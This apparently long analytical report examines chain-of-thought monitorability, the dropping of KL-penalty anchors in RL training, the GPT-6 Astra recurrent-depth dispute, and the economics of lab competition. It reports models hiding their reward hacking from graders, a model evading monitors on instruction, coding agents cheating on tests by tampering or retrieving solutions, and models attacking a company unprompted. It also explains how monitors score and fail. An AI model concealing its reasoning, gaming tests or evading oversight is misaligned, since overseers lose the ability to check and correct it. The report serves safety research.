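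A strong KL penalty would limit changes in the wording, but UK AISI found in coding experiments that it can also make the wording less honest. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 is a more direct remedy. When DeepSeek tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning stayed consistent in language, whereas without the reward it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

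That is a small loss of performance, but the reward encourages only one part of readability, since a page of irrelevant English would receive the maximum score. The loss may also be larger for a frontier model. Koller proves that nobody can limit language drift without also limiting expected reward, and concludes that monitorability can't improve at the frontier without some loss of performance. The theorem doesn't determine the size of that loss, which can be large or almost zero. DeepSeek's test suggests it is almost zero for a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. Koller's experiments suggest that the pressure to drift is greatest on tasks where there is nothing to imitate.

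OpenAI chose not to score its models' reasoning during training. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explains why in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). A model has no direct incentive to hide misaligned ideas in its reasoning when training rewards only the outcome, but it may learn to write whatever graders like if they also score the reasoning. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, largely to avoid later pressure to make it more presentable. A secondary reason was to prevent competitors from copying it. Leaving the reasoning unscored avoids teaching a model to conceal things, but it also leaves the language free to drift in the way that Koller describes.

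### The GPT-6 Astra dispute

At the start of September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of the model with recurrent depth. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, each token passes once through a stack of layers before the model writes the next token. With recurrent depth, also called looping, each token passes through some of those layers several times. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times, for example, each token gets 120 layers' worth of computation instead of 60, with no extra parameters or text.

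Text carries little information from one step of reasoning to the next. Each token a model writes is one entry from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000, so it carries at most about 18 bits, and anyone can read it. A loop inside the model passes along thousands of numbers that people can't read. The more a model can do inside the loop, the less it has to write.

Lower computing costs make looped models commercially attractive. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Business customers were complaining about their AI bills at the time. Rivals also find hidden reasoning harder to copy by training on it.

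Critics responded before OpenAI had published any test results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design potentially reckless. He noted that investigators had relied on reasoning text to work out what happened in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative.

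Several experts in Kahn's report were less worried about Astra itself than about the example it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might. This argument doesn't depend on how much looping Astra uses. If one leading lab saves money with a little looping, a competitor has a reason to try a bit more, and each step may look harmless compared with the last.

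Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. Monitoring might well get harder, he wrote, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". His position was somewhat awkward because he had co-written the 2025 position paper, which, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, had asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models' reasoning could be monitored.

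OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Astra scored lower mostly because it wrote less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra in almost every test environment. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, most of the gap closed, though Astra's reasoning was still less faithful or less clear in a few environments. Monitors that read only the model's actions did somewhat better with Astra than with Sol, but those that read both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

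OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is good for oversight, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed the instruction this often:

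| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model succeeded more often than Sol had. Monitors with access to its actions usually did far better than those that saw only its reasoning, though they also failed in some tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could carry out long, complicated reasoning without it showing in the text. It also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, so the model seems to be better behaved but harder to check. That difficulty somewhat weakens the evidence of better behavior, because developers rely partly on monitoring to find out how a model behaves.

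UK AISI, which tested Astra before release, found an even bigger change in what the model can do without written reasoning. It measured the difficulty, in minutes, of competition mathematics problems that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol. UK AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It also found that people could generally follow Astra's compressed style of reasoning, although more of the phrases had no clear meaning. UK AISI had only a short time for testing and made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitors in practice.

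### Intelligence or architecture?

Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out both architecture changes and direct pressure on the reasoning during training, as Gizmodo and others reported. Pachocki's essay, which appeared three days after the system card, is more detailed. It gives three reasons why OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning text is "progressively diminishing":

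- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs and with the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line around the reasoning it wants to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

The rise in controllability is good evidence for OpenAI's account. Recurrent depth might directly explain why a model writes less, but it is much less obvious why it would make a model better at writing its reasoning in lowercase. Models other than Astra are also highly controllable. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reported in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still scored higher on this kind of test than any current model. The trend also extends beyond one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill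 and colleagues (2026), in the UK AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The critics' best evidence is the silent mathematics result, which rose more than eightfold in one generation, from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. Recurrent depth could help explain the jump because it adds computation between written tokens. Greater general intelligence should also have improved silent reasoning, but critics doubted that it could explain such a break from the earlier trend. Contamination might explain part of the jump. OpenAI says it used recurrent depth sparingly, but outsiders can't easily assess that without knowing how many loops or layers were involved.

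A fair test would compare two models of Astra's size, one looped and one not, trained on the same data with the same RL. Without that test, it is easier to argue that the looped design was a concession than that the whole decline was. OpenAI adopted a method that saves computing power and makes some reasoning invisible, at a time when its own researchers were relying heavily on visible reasoning. That doesn't establish how much the method reduced visibility, and Astra's increased control over its reasoning probably has other causes.

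### OpenAI's two studies

OpenAI published a broader answer on November 10. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), its researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability, which were the ability to solve problems without written reasoning and controllability. Pachocki and Korbak co-wrote the paper.

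Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved silent reasoning, while RL and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call their measures of both imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

This partly supports both sides of the September argument. Three of the four factors have nothing to do with looping, which fits OpenAI's claim that the decline would have happened without it. But the study also lists architecture as a cause of better silent reasoning, as the critics had said. Architecture therefore can't be dismissed as a cause in general, though the finding covers "some architectural changes" and needn't mean that Astra's limited use of loops had a large effect.

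The result for RL is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier work. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability rises with model size but falls quickly with more post-training and with longer reasoning. It described the low controllability scores at the time as good news for monitoring. Readers could have concluded that more RL would keep reasoning hard to manipulate, but by November RL was listed among the things that can make manipulation easier.

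The fall that OpenAI saw in March could have been a side effect of length, since RL has often taught models to reason at greater length and long reasoning is harder to control. But length can't explain why Astra scored nearly four times as high as Sol in texts of the same length. A more likely explanation is that RL itself has changed. Training an agent to follow detailed instructions, send messages and work with other AIs gives it much more practice at managing what it writes for different readers than training on mathematics problems does, and Pachocki's first reason suggests that some of this carries over into the reasoning. If so, the effect depends on what the RL rewards, and "more RL" was too coarse a description in both studies.

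Model-generated data is the other cause of higher controllability in the November study. Several open developers now run SFT largely on the output of earlier models. If closed labs do the same, each model learns to reason partly from a predecessor that RL had already changed, and the original human examples have less influence.

### Better imitation also makes reasoning less visible

Pretraining has a standard measure of success called perplexity, which is

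exp(−average log-probability of the actual next token)

A model that always gives the right next token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and labs work hard to reduce it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity reliably turn into models that can do more without written reasoning. A small example shows why this would happen. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =" in a document, a model has to produce 408, and the document usually doesn't show the working. People leave out most of their working when they write. A model that predicts their text well has to do the missing steps internally, in the space of one token.

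The evidence is correlational, and models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, newer and better trained in other ways. But the mechanism is plausible, and Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about pretraining. draganover adds that architectural changes such as looping can further increase what models can do silently, and asks every frontier lab to publish how its models' perplexity relates to this ability.

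If this is right, some of the loss of readable reasoning comes from imitating people more accurately. A behavioural anchor would not help with that part, because a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, however strong, preserves whatever that model could already do without writing out its reasoning. Labs are unlikely to stop improving pretraining to keep reasoning readable, since lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining.

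### Reasoning that graders read by mistake

Two of the leading labs have also trained on reasoning text by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had access to the reasoning during some of the RL for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores fed into the reward. OpenAI found the errors by running a newly built detection system on past training. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and kept its policy of not grading reasoning.

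OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation, which mostly agreed with it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. Graders with access to the reasoning disagreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access disagreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training. Redwood estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

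The other 20% comes from the scale of RL. OpenAI's comparison of graders might miss an effect that appeared in only 1% of cases. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts made by GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the whole run produced ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, an effect in 1% of those graded attempts would still have involved 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more RL than in almost any published study of how training damages monitorability. OpenAI ran experiments with more affected samples than in the released models and saw no substantial change in the properties it tested. But a model might learn to stop mentioning one rare and worrying thing without otherwise changing its reasoning, and an average score wouldn't show that. Redwood put the chance that the error had suppressed statements of this kind at roughly 3%.

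Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger share of its training. According to Redwood, graders could see the reasoning of the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of RL episodes. The effect depends on what the graders were scoring and whether the reasoning changed their scores, so the damage was not necessarily five times that at OpenAI.

A small Google experiment suggests what direct pressure can do when it is less diluted. Cheng quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, for which Google analysed an existing training run that was not part of any production model. During training, solutions with the features of reward hacking became 26% more common in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model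 kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

Google's result supports the rule against grading a model's reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic broke by mistake. The mistake matters even when average scores hold up, because the model in Google's run hacked more while talking about it less. Redwood considers two other threats to readability at least as important as accidental grading: SFT on the outputs of earlier models, and spillover, in which training on a model's visible answers also changes how it reasons. A lab that never grades the reasoning could still lose readability through either one.

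### Outcome RL doesn't always make things worse

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reasoning can become more monitorable early in outcome RL training, even when monitorability isn't rewarded. The improvement depended heavily on the training data, so a developer can't count on it.

OpenAI's earlier work was fairly reassuring too. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced the scoring method the company later used for Astra, found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor and that RL at the scale of the time had not materially reduced monitorability. RL that teaches a model to think at greater length can therefore help, because it gives monitors more to read. Astra fits this pattern, as it reasons more briefly than earlier models and most of its monitorability deficit disappears at equal length. Training for efficiency therefore threatens readability even when a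 lab has no wish to hide anything. Labs have good reasons to reward shorter reasoning, since customers pay for reasoning tokens and wait for them.

Developers may also be able to train for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

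I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about what the model will produce, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains after an observer reads the reasoning. If a model gives a safe answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning lets an observer predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information. Reasoning unrelated to the answer would provide none.

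This reward uses no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one, which was the danger in Google's experiment. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models deliberately made less monitorable, one by compressing its reasoning, one by training it against a monitor, and one by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, the extra stage made unsafe responses easier to predict.

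Koller's theorem doesn't rule this out, because reasoning that drifts from ordinary language can still reveal a lot about the answer, and fluent English can reveal nothing. Bakker and Anwar's method could produce reasoning that is informative but unreadable to humans, because rewarding mutual information would also reward a private code that predicted the output. Their tests with actual monitors suggest that this didn't happen, but a long training run on a frontier model would optimize the reward much harder.

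Labs can also get readable reasoning without a new training method. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing power to reach the same answer, so a lab that used it would have to charge more for the same performance or accept a lower margin.

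## Is competition the reason, or is it engineering?

Engineering explains better than competition why developers dropped the KL penalty, though competition may have made them quicker to drop it. No public evidence shows a lab removing an imitation constraint that it believed it needed for safety. Nearly all the evidence about training decisions comes from open-weight developers. The market data also cover closed labs, but they describe finished models, so they can't show how any one training setting affected sales.

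Competition could influence a setting like β if a looser anchor raises a benchmark score, the developer advertises that score at launch, and the launch brings in users, revenue or investment. Researchers have studied parts of this chain separately, and some links are much stronger than others.

### What a higher score is worth

The link between the KL penalty and the score is the weakest. In matched runs, removing the penalty raised the score by a few points at most, and the true gain may be zero. RL as a whole matters far more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A lab therefore has good reason to put a lot of effort into tuning its RL stage, even if this one setting contributes little.

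Prices give a rough idea of what a small gain in ability might earn. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They measured ability with the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks. Prices were about 3.9% higher for each extra point on the index.

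If the index weights its benchmarks equally, a gain of 0.6 points on one of them raises the index by 0.075 points, which corresponds to a 0.3% higher price. The largest gain in the matched runs, 3.6 points, corresponds to a 1.8% higher price. These figures are correlations, and the index on its own explained only 10% of the variation in price. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score. On price alone, a company would therefore have little reason to remove the penalty.

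Rankings can make small gains much more valuable. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses developers who are rewarded only for having the top model on a leaderboard. Under that assumption, a developer who trails by half a point earns the full reward by gaining 0.6 points, while one who trails by five points earns nothing from the same gain. Developers also have many rankings to compete for, such as those limited to open-weight models.

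Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, use a smoother incentive, in which each developer maximises its average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of investment. Their data come from LM Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. On the usual rating scale, a model that leads another by d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

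A gain of 10 points raises a model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to 51.4%. Against a rival 300 points behind, the same gain raises it from 84.9% to 85.6%, half as much. Small gains therefore matter most when rivals are close. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times.

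Developers also improve most where they lag. For every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next release improved by an extra 4.8 points in that category. Competition could explain this pattern, but so could weak areas being easier to fix, or developers copying published methods from whoever was ahead. Raman and colleagues therefore make no claim about cause.

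A company that only wants a higher rank has easier options than changing β. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called, let a few favoured providers test many versions of a model in private and release only the best one. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance alone gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies another option, training on the benchmark's test data. So even strong leaderboard incentives don't imply much pressure to loosen anchors in particular.

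Companies use benchmark scores to promote new models. CNBC reported that when Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, it advertised coding scores close to Claude Opus 4.5's and, on some tests, above Gemini 3 Pro's. Investment analysts use scores too. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its advantage over competitors, and cited its 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. That lead is almost 18 times the 0.6 points gained by removing the penalty in the fullest set of matched runs.

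### From a launch to users and money

New models gain users quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its traffic, and none of them had existed in February, according to Demirer and colleagues. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of a new model jumps at launch and settles within a few weeks.

But users don't choose a model by its score alone. In spring 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without extended reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude still got more use on OpenRouter. Fradkin suggests this could be because of qualities that benchmarks don't measure, a strong brand, or better integration with coding tools. When Claude 3.7 came out, it took most of its use from the previous Claude and little from rivals.

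Most customers also choose models that are not the best available. At the end of 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter's traffic went to models scoring about 0.6 or lower on the Intelligence Index (here on a scale from 0 to 1), while the best available model scored above 0.7. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the traffic they could match to ratings. A model 150 points behind wins only about 30% of its comparisons with the leader. Customers seem to want a model near the frontier, but they rarely choose between models based on a difference of a few points.

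Programming is probably the exception. It made up almost half of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025, and programmers chose more capable models than any other group, with an average index of 0.51 against 0.32 for translation. OpenRouter's customers are unusually technical, so programming is a smaller share of AI use elsewhere.

Users will evidently try a new model without an advertised score or a brand. Six days before Zhipu announced GLM-5, OpenRouter began offering the model anonymously as Pony Alpha. It processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5*. But it was free, so this reveals little about what users would pay for.

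Investors react to launches more dramatically. Lv's *Zhipu AI Pops After Chinese Startup Launches New Foundation Model* reports that Zhipu's shares closed 29% higher on the day it launched GLM-5. They rose about 120% in the week while the Hang Seng Tech Index barely moved, according to Bloomberg's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026). That rise is hard to interpret because shares in MiniMax, which had also launched a model, rose about 40%, and Chinese policymakers had just called for wider use of AI. The reaction to the launch of GLM-5.2 in June is even harder to interpret. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026) reports a one-day rise of 32.8%, but Washington had just ordered the suspension of top American models overseas.

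Chang and Feng, in the *South China Morning Post*, report a more direct connection to revenue. After GLM-5.2 launched, JPMorgan raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue for 2026 to 2030 by 7% to 16%. A forecast isn't revenue, and the bank was judging the whole product, but this is the clearest case of a model launch changing a professional estimate of a developer's income.

Larger samples suggest that investors respond more to releases in general than to scores. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looked at 29 releases by frontier developers and found that the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1% over the three days around a release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) looked at 47 releases and found that long-term US government bond yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about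 as much around open ones. The model's Arena score made no meaningful difference, but bond yields reflect expectations for the whole economy, so they are a poor measure of competition between two labs.

On January 27, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value after DeepSeek released R1. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) connects the fall to DeepSeek's claim to have matched OpenAI's o1, with 79.8% against 79.2% on AIME 2024, a lead well within chance. The reported training cost of under $6 million was much more alarming for a company that sells the chips. Investors seem to have reacted to a cheap model being about as good as an expensive one, and a slightly lower score would probably have had the same effect.

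### Consistency, guessing and cheating

If developers tune their training to public scores, they may pay too little attention to what those scores don't measure, such as consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, with each question written in four versions. From repeated attempts, they computed the usual score, which is the chance that a single answer is correct. They also computed the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

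The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. If their errors were random, that average would be about 61% (0.97^16), so the errors must cluster on particular questions. The same five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on the stricter measure, so models with nearly identical scores on a normal leaderboard can differ by about 12 points in how reliable they are for a customer.

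A developer that chose β by single-try accuracy could miss a change of that size. It isn't clear which way the change would go. RL without a penalty tends to make outputs more uniform, which could make a model more consistently right, or more consistently wrong on questions it hasn't learned to answer. Kelly and colleagues compared finished models, not training methods, so their results don't settle this.

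Many benchmarks also reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages −0.6. A pass-or-fail reward has the same bias as the first test, so a developer can train a model to guess and see its score improve. Artificial Analysis separately measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have declined.

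The most striking numbers concern cheating. In *The Verification Horizon (2026)*, Alibaba's Qwen team describes training coding agents on real software problems, with a set of tests as the reward. The team then filtered out badly specified problems and monitored the agents for suspicious behaviour during training. Across three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark, the results changed as follows:

| | Solved by cheating | Solved honestly | Total |
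|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter and monitor | 28.57% | 40.22% | 68.79% |
| With both | 0.56% | 60.53% | 61.09% |

The totals are correct only if both rates are shares of all problems. In that case, the model that cheated less solved 50% more problems without cheating, but its total was 7.7 points lower. It would have ranked lower on a leaderboard that counted every passed test. Pressure to raise scores could therefore favor a worse product, although Qwen, which competes in this market, chose to remove the cheating.

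### What the engineering explanations predict

Lambert argues that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models, so the KL penalty is less necessary. If this is why developers dropped it, we would expect them to have dropped it first in mathematics and coding, and kept it longer where a learned model supplies the reward. The record mostly fits this pattern. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero dropped the penalty for checkable problems, and DeepSeek advised a weak penalty or none in mathematics but varied it elsewhere. Microsoft's recipe fits less well, because it has no KL term even though one of its specialist models was trained for helpfulness and safety, which no program can fully check.

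Qwen's experience limits this argument. In an environment already secured against obvious tricks, agents solved 60% of the training problems overall. Attempts that tampered with the testing software succeeded only 41% of the time, but attempts that retrieved the published solution succeeded 72% of the time, so training on passed tests would tend to make retrieval more common. Qwen responded with better checks and monitoring, and did not present a tighter anchor as the remedy. Developers may reasonably think that the way to close a loophole in the tests is to fix the tests.

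Competition would produce much the same pattern. Programs can check answers in mathematics and coding, but companies also advertise their scores in both. Separating the two explanations would require a skill that customers value but programs can't check, or one that programs can check but customers don't value. Natural-sounding prose comes close to the first. Zhipu dropped the KL penalty in GLM-5's reasoning stage but added human-written answers as an anchor in its general stage, where answers are harder to check. That supports the engineering explanation, but a competitive company would do the same if customers disliked formulaic writing. This suggests that competition can tighten an anchor when customers notice what it protects. Logic puzzles fit the second case, since they are easy to check and customers don't buy models to solve them. NVIDIA's prolonged training included puzzles but used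 the same penalty for every task, so it doesn't separate the explanations.

Long agent runs are another engineering reason. An agent may take more than 20 turns on a task, and its developer may update the model before the agent finishes. The numerical mismatch between generation and training also adds up over a long attempt. Suppose each token's log-probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, the error in the whole attempt's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the attempt's probability is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Over 20,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the factor is about 4.

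Lambert concludes that runs now fail because of drift from the sampler rather than from the starting model. In TMax, the recipe for command-line agents, instability increased after 10 turns and didn't appear in runs of fewer than five. If so, developers should have added sampler trust regions as they moved to agents, and they did. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both ignore tokens whose probabilities have shifted too far from the sampler's.

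Lambert also describes a newer method, DPPO, which measures the shift as a difference in probability instead of a ratio. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 becomes ten times as likely, but the difference is negligible. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the model's behaviour far more, even though the ratio is only 1.2.

Sampler drift explains why developers added trust regions better than it explains why they dropped the KL penalty. A recipe can use both, as NVIDIA's did. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero dropped the penalty in March 2025 for mathematics and other reasoning problems, before long agent runs became the main concern. At most, sampler drift explains why nobody has had a strong reason to bring the penalty back.

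The memory needed to store a reference model explains even less. Mistral did give this reason for Magistral, but Zhipu dropped GLM-5's reference model and then used several earlier checkpoints as teachers at the end of training. Other large developers have adopted similar methods, so they evidently accept the memory use of extra models when they think the result is worth it. Memory is more likely to matter to a university group with a few GPUs.

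Copying explains the spread of the practice well. If teams copy recipes, unrelated groups should end up with the same arbitrary settings, and some should give no reason for them. GLM-5 uses exactly the same clipping limits as DAPO, MiniMax cited other recent recipes when it dropped the penalty, and Microsoft omitted the penalty without comment. Faulty penalty formulas also spread by copying, through public code libraries.

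Not every team inherited its β of zero, though. Lambert notes that open-instruct, the Allen Institute's public training library, now uses a fixed β of 0.05, so the institute's researchers presumably chose zero deliberately for OLMo 3. Copying also can't explain why the first teams dropped the penalty. Competition may still be why others copied them so readily, since a team with a deadline has less time to test whether a borrowed setting suits its own model.

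### Developers with less to sell

Many developers outside the market also dropped the penalty, which suggests that market pressure was not the only reason to do so. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained OLMo 3 with β at zero, and Ivison and colleagues did the same for TMax. Tsinghua University co-developed DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which also dropped the penalty. None of these groups needed to win customers from OpenAI, though Tsinghua's partners were companies.

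This is good evidence that a lab can reach β = 0 without commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence that commercial pressure has no effect on the labs that face it, because academic and non-profit groups are also under competitive pressure and differ from companies in other ways. They compete for citations, grants and the title of best open model, often on the same benchmarks. They also read the commercial developers' papers and build on their models. They have less to lose from a model that behaves oddly, since few people will use it, and might drop the penalty for that reason even if companies drop it because of competition.

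NVIDIA's ProRL team, by contrast, kept a small penalty, with regular resets, because it helped training to continue. NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so its researchers may be under less pressure to top a leaderboard with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The case is evidence against the idea that developers remove every restraint they can. But it doesn't help to distinguish engineering from competition as the reason, because a team that cared only about scores would also have kept a penalty that improved them.

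Zhipu's stated reason for dropping the penalty, "to accelerate RL improvement", fits both explanations too. Any team would like to reach the same accuracy with less computing power. A company with rivals also has a reason to hurry, because the leading model on OpenRouter usually keeps its place for only a few months. If a model would lead for three months and its rivals' launch dates are fixed, two more weeks of training would use up about 15% of that time. Zhipu had listed its shares on January 8, 2026, and had announced a release for around the Spring Festival in February. This schedule probably influenced its training choices, but nothing Zhipu has published shows that it did.

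Competition probably affects anchors mostly through speed. The matched experiments provide stronger evidence that training without a penalty speeds up early learning than that it raises the final score. A faster run is also worth more to a company racing to launch than to a university that can wait another two weeks.

### Three claims about motive

People who say that competition leads labs to loosen anchors may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

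The mildest claim is that labs remove imitation constraints because they expect better performance. This is well supported for open-weight developers, since several of them, including DAPO's team, Skywork and Zhipu, give that reason. It is less certain that they were right about the size of the benefit. Nobody outside the leading closed labs knows whether those labs made the same choice, or why.

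A stronger claim is that labs drop imitation constraints sooner than they would without rivals. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Companies have reason to prefer a faster training recipe because launches affect share prices and user numbers, leads are short, and the frontier has become more crowded. But no study connects a change in a rival's position to a change in a training setting, and the non-profit developers adopted the same setting within months of the commercial ones. Competition would be a more convincing explanation if commercial developers had clearly moved first and others had followed reluctantly, but the published dates don't show that.

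The most serious claim is that labs drop anchors while believing that doing so is unsafe. There is no public evidence of this for the KL penalty. The published recipes discuss the penalty in terms of stability, exploration and cost, and research on reward hacking gives developers little reason to think that a β of 0.001 was protecting anyone. Some choices by labs count against the claim. DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language, and Qwen accepted fewer passed tests to remove cheating. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's design comes closer to supporting the claim. Critics warned that the design would make reasoning harder to monitor, but OpenAI says it limited the technique for that reason. The lack of public evidence is also less reassuring about closed labs, because they publish so little about their training.

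Dated records of training decisions would do most to settle these questions. A lab's own comparison of runs with and without an anchor, on both safety tests and benchmark scores, would help test the claim about performance. A written warning from the lab's safety staff, dated before the decision, would help test the claim about belief if the reply were also available. If the reply cited a competitor's launch date, it would also be strong evidence for the claim about rivals.

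Outsiders could also look at sudden changes in competition. R1's release in January 2025 surprised the American labs. If competition speeds up the loosening of constraints, those labs' training settings should have changed soon afterwards, and more in runs close to a launch than in long-term research. The American order of June 2026 reduced competition by removing some of Zhipu's strongest competitors from foreign markets while it lasted. A Zhipu recipe from that period with slower training or stronger anchors would suggest that competition had been hurrying the company. That evidence would be ambiguous, though, because the chance to win those competitors' customers might have made Zhipu hurry even more.

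## What do economic models of AI competition predict?

Most economic models predict that competing labs will take more risk than they would if they decided together, as long as the risk gives them a big enough advantage over rivals. When the advantage is small, some of these models predict that labs will be fully cautious. Competition can even raise spending on safety when customers pay for it.

The players in these models choose how fast to develop AI or how much to spend on safety. None of the models includes a behavioural anchor. The results are mathematical, apart from one experiment with volunteers recruited online, and none is based on data about the training choices of open-weight or closed labs.

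### A two-lab example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Two equally good labs compete for a prize of 100, so each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected prize of 50. If only one lab loosens its imitation constraint, its chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points and its rival's falls by 10. Each loosening also adds a 4% chance of a disaster in which both labs lose 100, whichever lab caused it.

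| | B keeps its anchor | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its anchor | A 50, B 50 | A 36, B 56 |
| A loosens | A 56, B 36 | A 42, B 42 |

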